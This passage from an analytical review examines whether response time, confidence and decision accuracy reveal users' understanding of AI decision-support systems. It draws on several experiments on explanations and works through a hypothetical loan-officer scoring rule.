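The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the plainly wrong option. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow it. All of them had already made the same choice as the system, so they had little reason to read on. A few may have read the instruction and ignored it because it contradicted the facts about the student.

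The difference in time is weaker evidence that people skipped the explanations than the hidden instruction is. The difference did not vary significantly between the groups, even though one group had no explanation to skip. People who disagree with a suggestion need time to reconsider their choice, whether or not they have anything to read.

Participants who spent little time on the final choice were still as accurate as those who spent longer:

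| Time taken over the final choice | Correct final choices |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

The choices in the top row took under two seconds, which is too short for anyone to study a written explanation. Many of these participants had probably seen that the system agreed with them and clicked the same answer again, and people tend to be quicker on easy cases anyway. Yet by Schmidt and Biessmann's standard of speed and accuracy, these choices would show the most understanding. The group with coloured highlighting had no system reasoning to understand, because the researchers had fixed that system's suggestions in advance and worked backwards from them to produce the explanations.

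An experienced loan officer could work the same way for years, forming an opinion of each applicant, glancing at the screen, and moving on when the system agrees. The officer's decisions would be just as fast and usually right if the explanations were blank.

### Response time as a measure of dependence

Some researchers use response time to measure how much people depend on a system, which is almost the opposite of using it to measure understanding. Yamani and McCarley (2016), in *Workload Capacity*, asked people to make quick decisions under uncertainty, with and without an automated aid. They warn that an average response time mixes the person's influence with the aid's, and can hide a change in the person's strategy. They therefore used the whole distribution of response times to calculate a measure called workload capacity. One version of it has this standard form:

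C(t) = ln S(person with aid) / [ln S(person alone) + ln S(aid alone)]

S is the share of cases still unanswered after time t, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after 5 seconds an officer working alone has not decided 60% of applications, and the system has not produced a recommendation for 50%. If the two work independently and the officer goes with whichever answer comes first, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of applications remain undecided, and C is 1. If the officer ignores the system, 60% remain undecided, and C is 0.42. A second version of the measure compares performance with that of someone who waits for both answers before responding.

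Yamani and McCarley found that people responded faster with the aid's diagnoses, and that they did not adjust their own pace in anticipation of them. These findings are useful for judging a system meant for urgent decisions, but they do not show whether anyone knew how the aid reached its diagnoses. An officer with a C of 1 might just be reading out the system's answers.

The same fall in response time can therefore count as evidence of understanding in one study and of dependence in another. Testing users without showing them the recommendation could determine which it is, but measuring time more precisely would not.

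### Confidence from the presence of an explanation

An explanation might make people more confident just by being there. To test this, a researcher can give some users an explanation unrelated to the case they are judging. If their confidence rises as much as it does with a real explanation, the content cannot be the reason.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of people. A forecasting system predicted a household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. For each forecast, the judges estimated which of four ranges the error fell in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In every condition, they saw the system's inputs, the contribution of each input, and figures for the system's overall accuracy. In two conditions, they also saw a written explanation, either of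 that forecast or of the forecast for a different week.

| Written explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Of a different week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the judges' confidence. The results give some support to this conclusion but do not establish it. The mismatched explanations raised confidence about two-thirds as much as the real ones did, and their effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant either, but that does not show that their effects were equal. All of the differences are small on a 5-point scale.

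In another of their experiments, the judges saw explanations only in earlier worked examples, and none for the forecast they were judging. Their confidence was the same as without any explanations (3.57), as we would expect if text raises confidence only while it is on the screen. In a further experiment, the researchers fed the forecasting system false figures for past weeks and asked the judges to flag unreliable forecasts. The explanations described the false figures as if they made sense. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations and 15% with them, and were about equally confident in both conditions.

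A language model's generated confidence rating may not rise and fall for the same reasons as a person's feeling of being sure. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, but this remains a guess. The closest result in people comes from Hong and Roth, who found that explanations raised confidence much more than accuracy. Those explanations had real content, though, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of having something to read.

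Spillner and colleagues found that when the system disagreed with participants who had no experience of AI, a written explanation led these participants to adopt its suggestion in 77% of cases where the suggestion was right and 73% of cases where it was wrong. The explanation was persuasive, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. These percentages come from one part of the sample, and the researchers did not test them statistically.

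### Reasoning text and self-assessment

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested how the format of a language model's reasoning text affects people's judgement of their own work. They had 559 people use an AI chatbot to help answer ten logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The chatbot answered half of the questions correctly.

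| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their correct answers | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Confidence in each answer (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw the full reasoning did significantly worse than the others but thought they had done just as well. Confidence in individual answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so this experiment does not show that reasoning text makes people surer of their answers.

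The full-reasoning group used a different language model because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, did not show its full reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the models' writing styles may have differed, and only the full-reasoning group had to press a button. The other two groups are easier to compare because they used the same model. Adding the summary raised people's trust and made the chatbot more enjoyable to use, but had no significant effect on their scores or confidence.

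In every group, participants' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the correct one only 56% to 59% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would be 50%. Participants' comments suggest that copying the chatbot's answers was one reason. In the full-reasoning group, 35% described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Someone who copies an answer has few clues about whether it is right, apart from how convincing it sounded.

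Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI were more confident than others (a correlation of 0.33), and their confidence was further from their accuracy. Asking people whether they think carefully would therefore not identify the well-informed ones.

### Explanations that make people less sure

Explanations can lower confidence, as they did in two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. The first experiment also tested what participants knew about the system. In it, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four apartments. For each apartment, they could use their own prediction or hand the decision to an AI system without seeing its answer. Part of the design varied what they saw beforehand. One group saw three worked examples and plots of how each of eight features, such as living space, affected the system's prices.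 The other group saw only the examples.

Agents who had seen the explanations expected to get 43.7% of prices right, meaning within 10% of the asking price, but got only 14.4% right. The other agents expected to get 54.2% right and got 10.8%. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the explanations reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 43.3 to 29.3 percentage points, which means the agents were better calibrated. Agents who had seen the explanations also handed more decisions to the system (54% compared with 41%) and made smaller errors on the ones they kept.

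The explanations did not, however, measurably improve the agents' knowledge of the system. In a forward simulation test, the researchers asked all the agents to guess what price the system would predict for each apartment. Those who had seen the explanations guessed no more accurately, and their beliefs about how the system weighed each feature did not change. Each agent made only four guesses, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but the agents showed no sign of having learned the detailed information in the plots.

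The second experiment suggests that the agents may have learned that the system's approach differed from their own, rather than how it worked. Workers in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans, and explanations again brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Their confidence fell by 6.5 percentage points on loans that people usually misjudged and by 3.6 points on loans that people usually judged well. The fall occurred mainly among participants who felt that the system's approach was unlike their own. Noticing a difference may be enough to make people doubt themselves, even if they could not say later what it was. This comparison between participants is less secure than the others, because the researchers grouped them by the opinions they gave after seeing the explanations, and people with different opinions may differ in other ways.

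These experiments show why neither a rise nor a fall in confidence should be treated as a measure of internalisation. The direct test found no difference in the estate agents' understanding of the system. A researcher who had recorded only their confidence might have concluded that the explanations had damaged that understanding, or, from their calibration alone, that the explanations had improved it.

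The estate agents' results may differ from those of the language-model judges because of when the explanation appeared. The agents studied the system's general pattern before they began pricing apartments and saw no explanation while pricing each one. They could compare the system's approach with their own, and they had no fluent text about the apartment they were pricing to reassure them.

### A false rule with fewer steps

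Even a user who studies the system carefully may settle on a false rule that is easier to apply than the true one. An officer who believes that the bank's system approves every income of at least 3 has much less to do than one who calculates 2 × income − debt:

| | Income-only rule | System's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scores to read | Income | Income and debt |
| Steps | Compare income with 3 | Double income, subtract debt, compare the total with 3 |
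| Time, at 1 second per score and 2 per step | 3 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Agreement with the system | 88% | 100% |

The times are based on rough assumptions that Bin Rawshan and colleagues made for CoXAM, and practice would shorten both. But the officer with the false rule would probably still be faster, because that officer skips a score and two calculations. Response time depends partly on the length of the rule a person uses, and a rule can be short because it leaves out something important.

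This officer could also have good grounds for confidence. If the bank gave feedback on all 25 combinations, the officer would find that the rule worked for 22 of them. An officer who then reported being 88% sure of every prediction would be perfectly calibrated on average, but still wouldn't know that the system uses debt. The officer would also be just as confident in the three wrong predictions, because applying the rule takes the same single step whether the answer is right or wrong.

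A colleague might use the true rule but make arithmetic mistakes on three of the 25 applicants. The two officers would have the same accuracy, but the one with the false rule would be faster and quite possibly more confident. In a related finding, Xuan and colleagues reported that people who read too much into an explanation tended to be more confident than those who recognised its limits.

### How far confidence follows accuracy

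One argument for using confidence as a measure is that people are often surest when they are right. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 participants to judge either whether defendants would reoffend or whether people had high incomes. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI system's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with if-then rules explaining them. Each participant made 50 decisions, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each one, and then found out whether they had been right.

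The researchers calculated each participant's average accuracy at each level of confidence. Within individuals, confidence and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.48. This is a substantial correlation, but confidence would be worse at predicting whether a single decision was correct, because averaging over several decisions removes some of the luck.

The correlation involves participants' confidence in the decision, not in their understanding of the system. For example, they rated how sure they were that a defendant would reoffend, not how sure they were of what the system would predict or why, and some participants worked alone, without a system.

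In the same experiment, people who saw the system's predictions were slightly more confident than those who worked alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference to confidence. This is evidence against the simple claim that the mere presence of explanations raises confidence.

Speed was a less reliable guide to accuracy than confidence was. Among people who judged incomes, those who took longer were more accurate, by about 1 percentage point for each extra second. Among those who judged defendants, speed and accuracy were almost unrelated. Ackerman and Koriat compared each child's answers with one another and found instead that slower answers were less likely to be correct. In their first experiment, the odds of a correct answer fell by 12% with each extra second.

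Both patterns can hold at once, because a person answers faster when they know the answer, while careful people take longer over every question and make fewer mistakes. A bank could therefore learn something about an officer's understanding by noting which applicants make that officer hesitate, but it would be unwise to assume that its fastest officers know the system best.

### When speed and confidence add information

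Response time and confidence overlap as predictors of accuracy, but neither is completely redundant. In all three of Ackerman and Koriat's experiments, each extra second of response time predicted 5% to 8% lower odds of a correct answer, even after the researchers accounted for confidence. An observer who knew both a child's confidence and response time could therefore judge the answer better than one who knew only the child's confidence.

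Their work was about child witnesses, where an investigator usually cannot check the answer and needs any clue to its accuracy. A researcher studying a decision-support system can check an officer's prediction against the software's output in every case, and so does not have to guess from speed or confidence whether it was right. Speed and confidence are more useful for questions that a correct prediction does not settle.

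One such question is whether the officer was guessing. If an officer is no more confident in correct predictions than in incorrect ones, some of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses.

A correct prediction also may not show which information the officer used. The system approves every applicant with an income of 4, so an officer can predict these approvals without considering debt. But debt still affects the total, which falls from 7 when debt is 1 to 3, the minimum for approval, when debt is 5. An officer who weighs debt against income would probably hesitate over the applicant with a debt of 5 and feel less sure, while one who ignores debt would treat both applicants alike. This hesitation would be a sign of knowledge, but a researcher who rewarded speed would give the officer a lower score for it.

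This comparison works only if the officer cannot see the recommendation or the explanation, and if the researcher compares the officer's response times with each other, not with a colleague's. It also needs many similar pairs of applicants, since anyone may pause for an unrelated reason. Even then, a clear pattern would show only that the officer takes debt into account. An officer who wrongly believes that the system compares income directly with debt would hesitate over the same applicant, so the researcher would still have to look at the answer to detect that mistake.

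## Whether better decisions show a better mental model

Banks and hospitals install decision-support systems to improve decisions, so many experiments on explanations record how often people decide correctly. Hoffman and colleagues would accept this measure as a substitute for testing users' mental models only if a small group took both kinds of test and the results agreed.

They also suggest comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with each other and with an expert's. If the best performers' models were no closer to the expert's, performance would be a poor substitute for measuring mental models directly. However, their suggested group of 10 to 12 people is too small to establish that the two measures agree. With 12 people, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

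### How much explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which tested decisions with right and wrong answers. One analysis, with 4,589 participants, compared people who received a system's advice and explanations with people who had no help. The other, with 7,706 participants, compared people who received both with people who received only the advice.

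People given advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains would be 5.2 and 0.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

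Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends partly on how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported all their results. The table shows the gain from adding explanations to advice.

| Studies included | Gain in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
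| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature weights | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and if-then rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The gain differed significantly between the three levels of risk of bias, although only four of the 33 studies were at high risk. Without those four, the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. In the comparison with no help, the gain was larger in the low-risk studies, so risk of bias did not inflate the results there.

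Feature weights were the only type of explanation with a significant gain, but the three types did not differ significantly. The intervals for the other two include both a useful benefit and some harm, so the analysis does not show that all types work equally well.

### One accuracy score, two kinds of behaviour

Haag's results bear only indirectly on mental models. To keep the studies comparable, Haag excluded those in which people predicted the system's output. Haag also excluded studies that showed explanations only after each task, in preparation for the next one, although those studies might reveal more about learning. Accuracy was the only outcome, and people can become more accurate without learning how a system works.

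When a decision has two options, a user's accuracy depends on how they treat correct and wrong advice:

accuracy = share of advice that is correct × acceptance of correct advice + share that is wrong × rejection of wrong advice

Suppose two loan officers with the same habits see explanations from a decision-support system. One then becomes more inclined to agree with the system, while the other becomes better at spotting its mistakes.

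| | Accepts correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Accuracy if 80% of advice is correct | Accuracy if 50% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either officer, before explanations | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| The officer who agrees more | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| The officer who spots more mistakes | 80% | 70% | 78% | 75% |

When the system is right 80% of the time, both officers' accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, although the first has only become easier to persuade. When the system is right half the time, the first officer gets worse and the second improves further. An average gain in accuracy does not show which of these changes has happened.

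Decisions may also fail to improve even when users understand the system better. If a system is almost never wrong, an officer who accepts all its recommendations will decide nearly perfectly, so even a complete understanding of the system could add very little.

### Good control with little knowledge

Hoffman and colleagues are cautious partly because of the experiments in Berry and Broadbent's *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). People practised controlling simulated systems and then answered written questions about them. Practice improved their control of the systems but not their answers.

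One of the systems was a sugar factory, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, describe in detail. Participants chose how many workers to employ and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. The factory followed this equation, with workers in hundreds, output in thousands of tons, and both between 1 and 12:

output = 2 × workers − previous output

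The program also moved the output up or down by 1,000 tons on about two-thirds of turns. Apart from these random changes, someone who had reached 9,000 tons could stay there without knowing the equation by employing 900 workers every time, because 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. But one question was what would happen if output was 6,000 tons and the next workforce was 900. The answer is 12,000 tons, and a participant who knew only that 900 workers kept output at 9,000 could easily get it wrong.

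In Berry and Broadbent's first experiment, people who controlled the factory better tended to do worse on the questions. Psychologists have cited this as evidence of two competing kinds of learning, one of which people cannot put into words. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. People who control the factory well keep it near the target, so they see less of how it behaves away from the target, but the questions cover the whole system. In two experiments, Buchner and colleagues found that better controllers saw a smaller variety of changes in output, and that people who saw a greater variety answered more questions correctly. Both patterns held only under certain conditions.

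Buchner and colleagues also expect that anyone who works out the equation will do well on both tasks. The relationship between performance and knowledge could therefore be negative early in learning and positive later. This is a problem for Hoffman and colleagues' proposal, because the two measures might agree well in a pilot group of experienced users but not in beginners.

The factory gave no recommendations or explanations, so these experiments concern people's knowledge of a process rather than of a decision-support system. But a loan officer could be in a similar position. If nearly all applicants at a branch have incomes of 4 or 5, the officer could make good decisions for years without seeing a case in which debt changed the outcome.

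### Knowledge that does not improve decisions

Berry and Broadbent also found the opposite mismatch, in which verbal instruction improved people's answers to the questions but not their control of the system. Their control improved only when they received instruction and also talked through what they were doing. Talking alone had no effect. People may therefore need some prompting to use what they know.

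Users may also understand how a decision-support system works without being able to tell when it is wrong. A loan officer who can calculate 2 × income − debt for every applicant knows exactly why the system rejects someone with income 3 and debt 4. But if the officer knows little about who repays loans, knowing the formula doesn't help them judge whether the rejection is a mistake.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from tasks in which people predict a system's answers carry over to tasks in which they use the system to make decisions. Their simulated system judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients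 it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answers. In another, 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal's fat content was above the percentage, and 65 of them saw both the system's recommendations and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the system's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by participants who made predictions | 62% | 38% |
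| Correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by participants who made decisions | 37% | 63% |

The results of the prediction experiment did not suggest that one explanation would be better for catching the system's mistakes. Participants' preferences also reversed between the two experiments, and those who made decisions preferred the explanation that left them more likely to follow wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

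The researchers suggest that effort explains the difference. People who have to predict a system's answer must study its explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar meals, so those making decisions may have accepted the recommendation rather than work through the list. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while deciding, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. This fits the researchers' suggestion, since thinking aloud may have made people pay more attention to the explanations.

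However, the prediction scores are weak evidence of what participants knew about the system. Buçinca and colleagues told them each meal's true fat content, so anyone who always predicted that the system would answer correctly would have scored 75%, well above the average of 64%. Participants could also see the explanation as they made each prediction. The results show that this prediction test was a poor guide to decisions, but a test that hid the explanations and included more of the system's mistakes might have been a better one.

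In the same study, people who saw explanations made 74% of decisions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations. The second group had just 19 people, and the statistical test treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

### Explanations that give wrong advice more weight

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from 0 to 100. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a rating from a simulated system. For three applicants, the system's rating was accurate, based on the judgement of six psychology students in a pilot study. For the other three, it was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bars showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade, had affected the rating.

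The bars gave clues to the system's mistakes. For one applicant, they showed the final grade counting strongly against the application, although the grade on the CV was above average. Participants who noticed this had a good reason to reject the system's rating. Yet people who saw the bars stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who did not, and they reported a better understanding of the system (3.04 compared with 2.58 out of 5). The bars made no significant difference when the ratings were accurate.

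The effect on inaccurate ratings comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. It is also unclear what the effect implies about participants' mental models. Some may have glanced at the bars without comparing them with the CV. Others may have understood that the system was marking the applicant down for the grade and assumed there was a good reason. The second group would have a more accurate model of the system, but both groups would give the applicant a low rating.

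Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how explanations might push decisions in opposite directions. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and the researchers recorded how the system's advice changed their answers. About half of the participants saw how each feature of the car had contributed to the advice. The researchers altered some of the data so that the system was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from right to wrong 1.0 times.

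Participants who saw explanations rated the system's reasoning as clearer. In the researchers' statistical model, this perceived clarity directly reduced harmful changes of mind by 0.26. But it also went with greater trust in the system's competence and a greater tendency to hold the system responsible for the outcome, which together increased harmful changes of mind by 0.43, for a net increase of 0.17.

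This account is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured feelings of clarity, trust and responsibility, and they did so after the task. Participants may have rated the system more favourably because they had followed its advice. The explanations had a correlation of only 0.11 with harmful changes, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The researchers also didn't test whether the participants who found the system's reasoning clear could describe it correctly.

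Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found no significant effect of explanations on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. As in their earlier study, participants judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. Some of the 298 participants had to make a first choice before seeing the system's suggestion. This raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 60%, although other researchers had recommended it as a precaution against over-reliance.

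Participants' final decisions were right 73% of the time, the same as the system's suggestions, but participants agreed with the system in only 73% of cases. These averages imply that they accepted about 82% of its correct suggestions and half of its wrong ones. They cannot have told good advice from bad by knowing how the system reasoned, because it did no reasoning. The researchers had fixed its suggestions in advance and generated explanations to match. Participants must have relied on what they knew about students.

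### Decisions that depend on knowing the system

Catching a system's mistakes is therefore better evidence of understanding than overall accuracy, but only if the user catches them for the right reason. Suppose the bank's records overstate some applicants' debts. Officers see the corrected debt scores, but the system still bases its recommendations on the old ones. The system's rule would give the right decision with the correct scores.

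| Applicant | System's recommendation | Correct decision | Officer who knows the rule | Officer who ignores debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 3, debt 4 corrected to 2 | Reject (total 2) | Approve (total 4) | Approve | Approve |
| Income 3, debt 5 corrected to 4 | Reject (total 1) | Reject (total 2) | Reject | Approve |
| Income 2, debt 3 corrected to 1 | Reject (total 1) | Approve (total 3) | Approve | Reject |

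Both officers correctly overrule the system for the first applicant, but the officer who ignores debt does so by luck and gets the other two wrong.

Even three correct decisions would not prove that an officer knew how the system worked, because someone new to the system who knew from experience which applicants repay loans might make the same ones. To distinguish knowledge of the system from knowledge of borrowers, the researcher needs a decision that depends on the system as well as the applicant.

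Choosing which records to check is a decision of this kind. Suppose the officers have not seen any corrected scores and have time to check the debts of only some rejected applicants. A lower debt score could turn a rejection into an approval for applicants with an income of 2 or 3, but the system would reject those with an income of 1 even with the lowest debt score. An officer who knows the rule would therefore check only applicants with an income of 2 or 3, while one who thinks the system ignores debt would see no reason to check anyone.

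An officer might still choose the right applicants just because they looked like borderline cases. The researcher could check for this by asking what debt score each applicant would need for the system to approve the loan. An officer who knows the rule would answer 1 for an income of 2, and 3 or less for an income of 3. The researcher should ask only after the officer has made all the choices, since thinking aloud may change how people decide.
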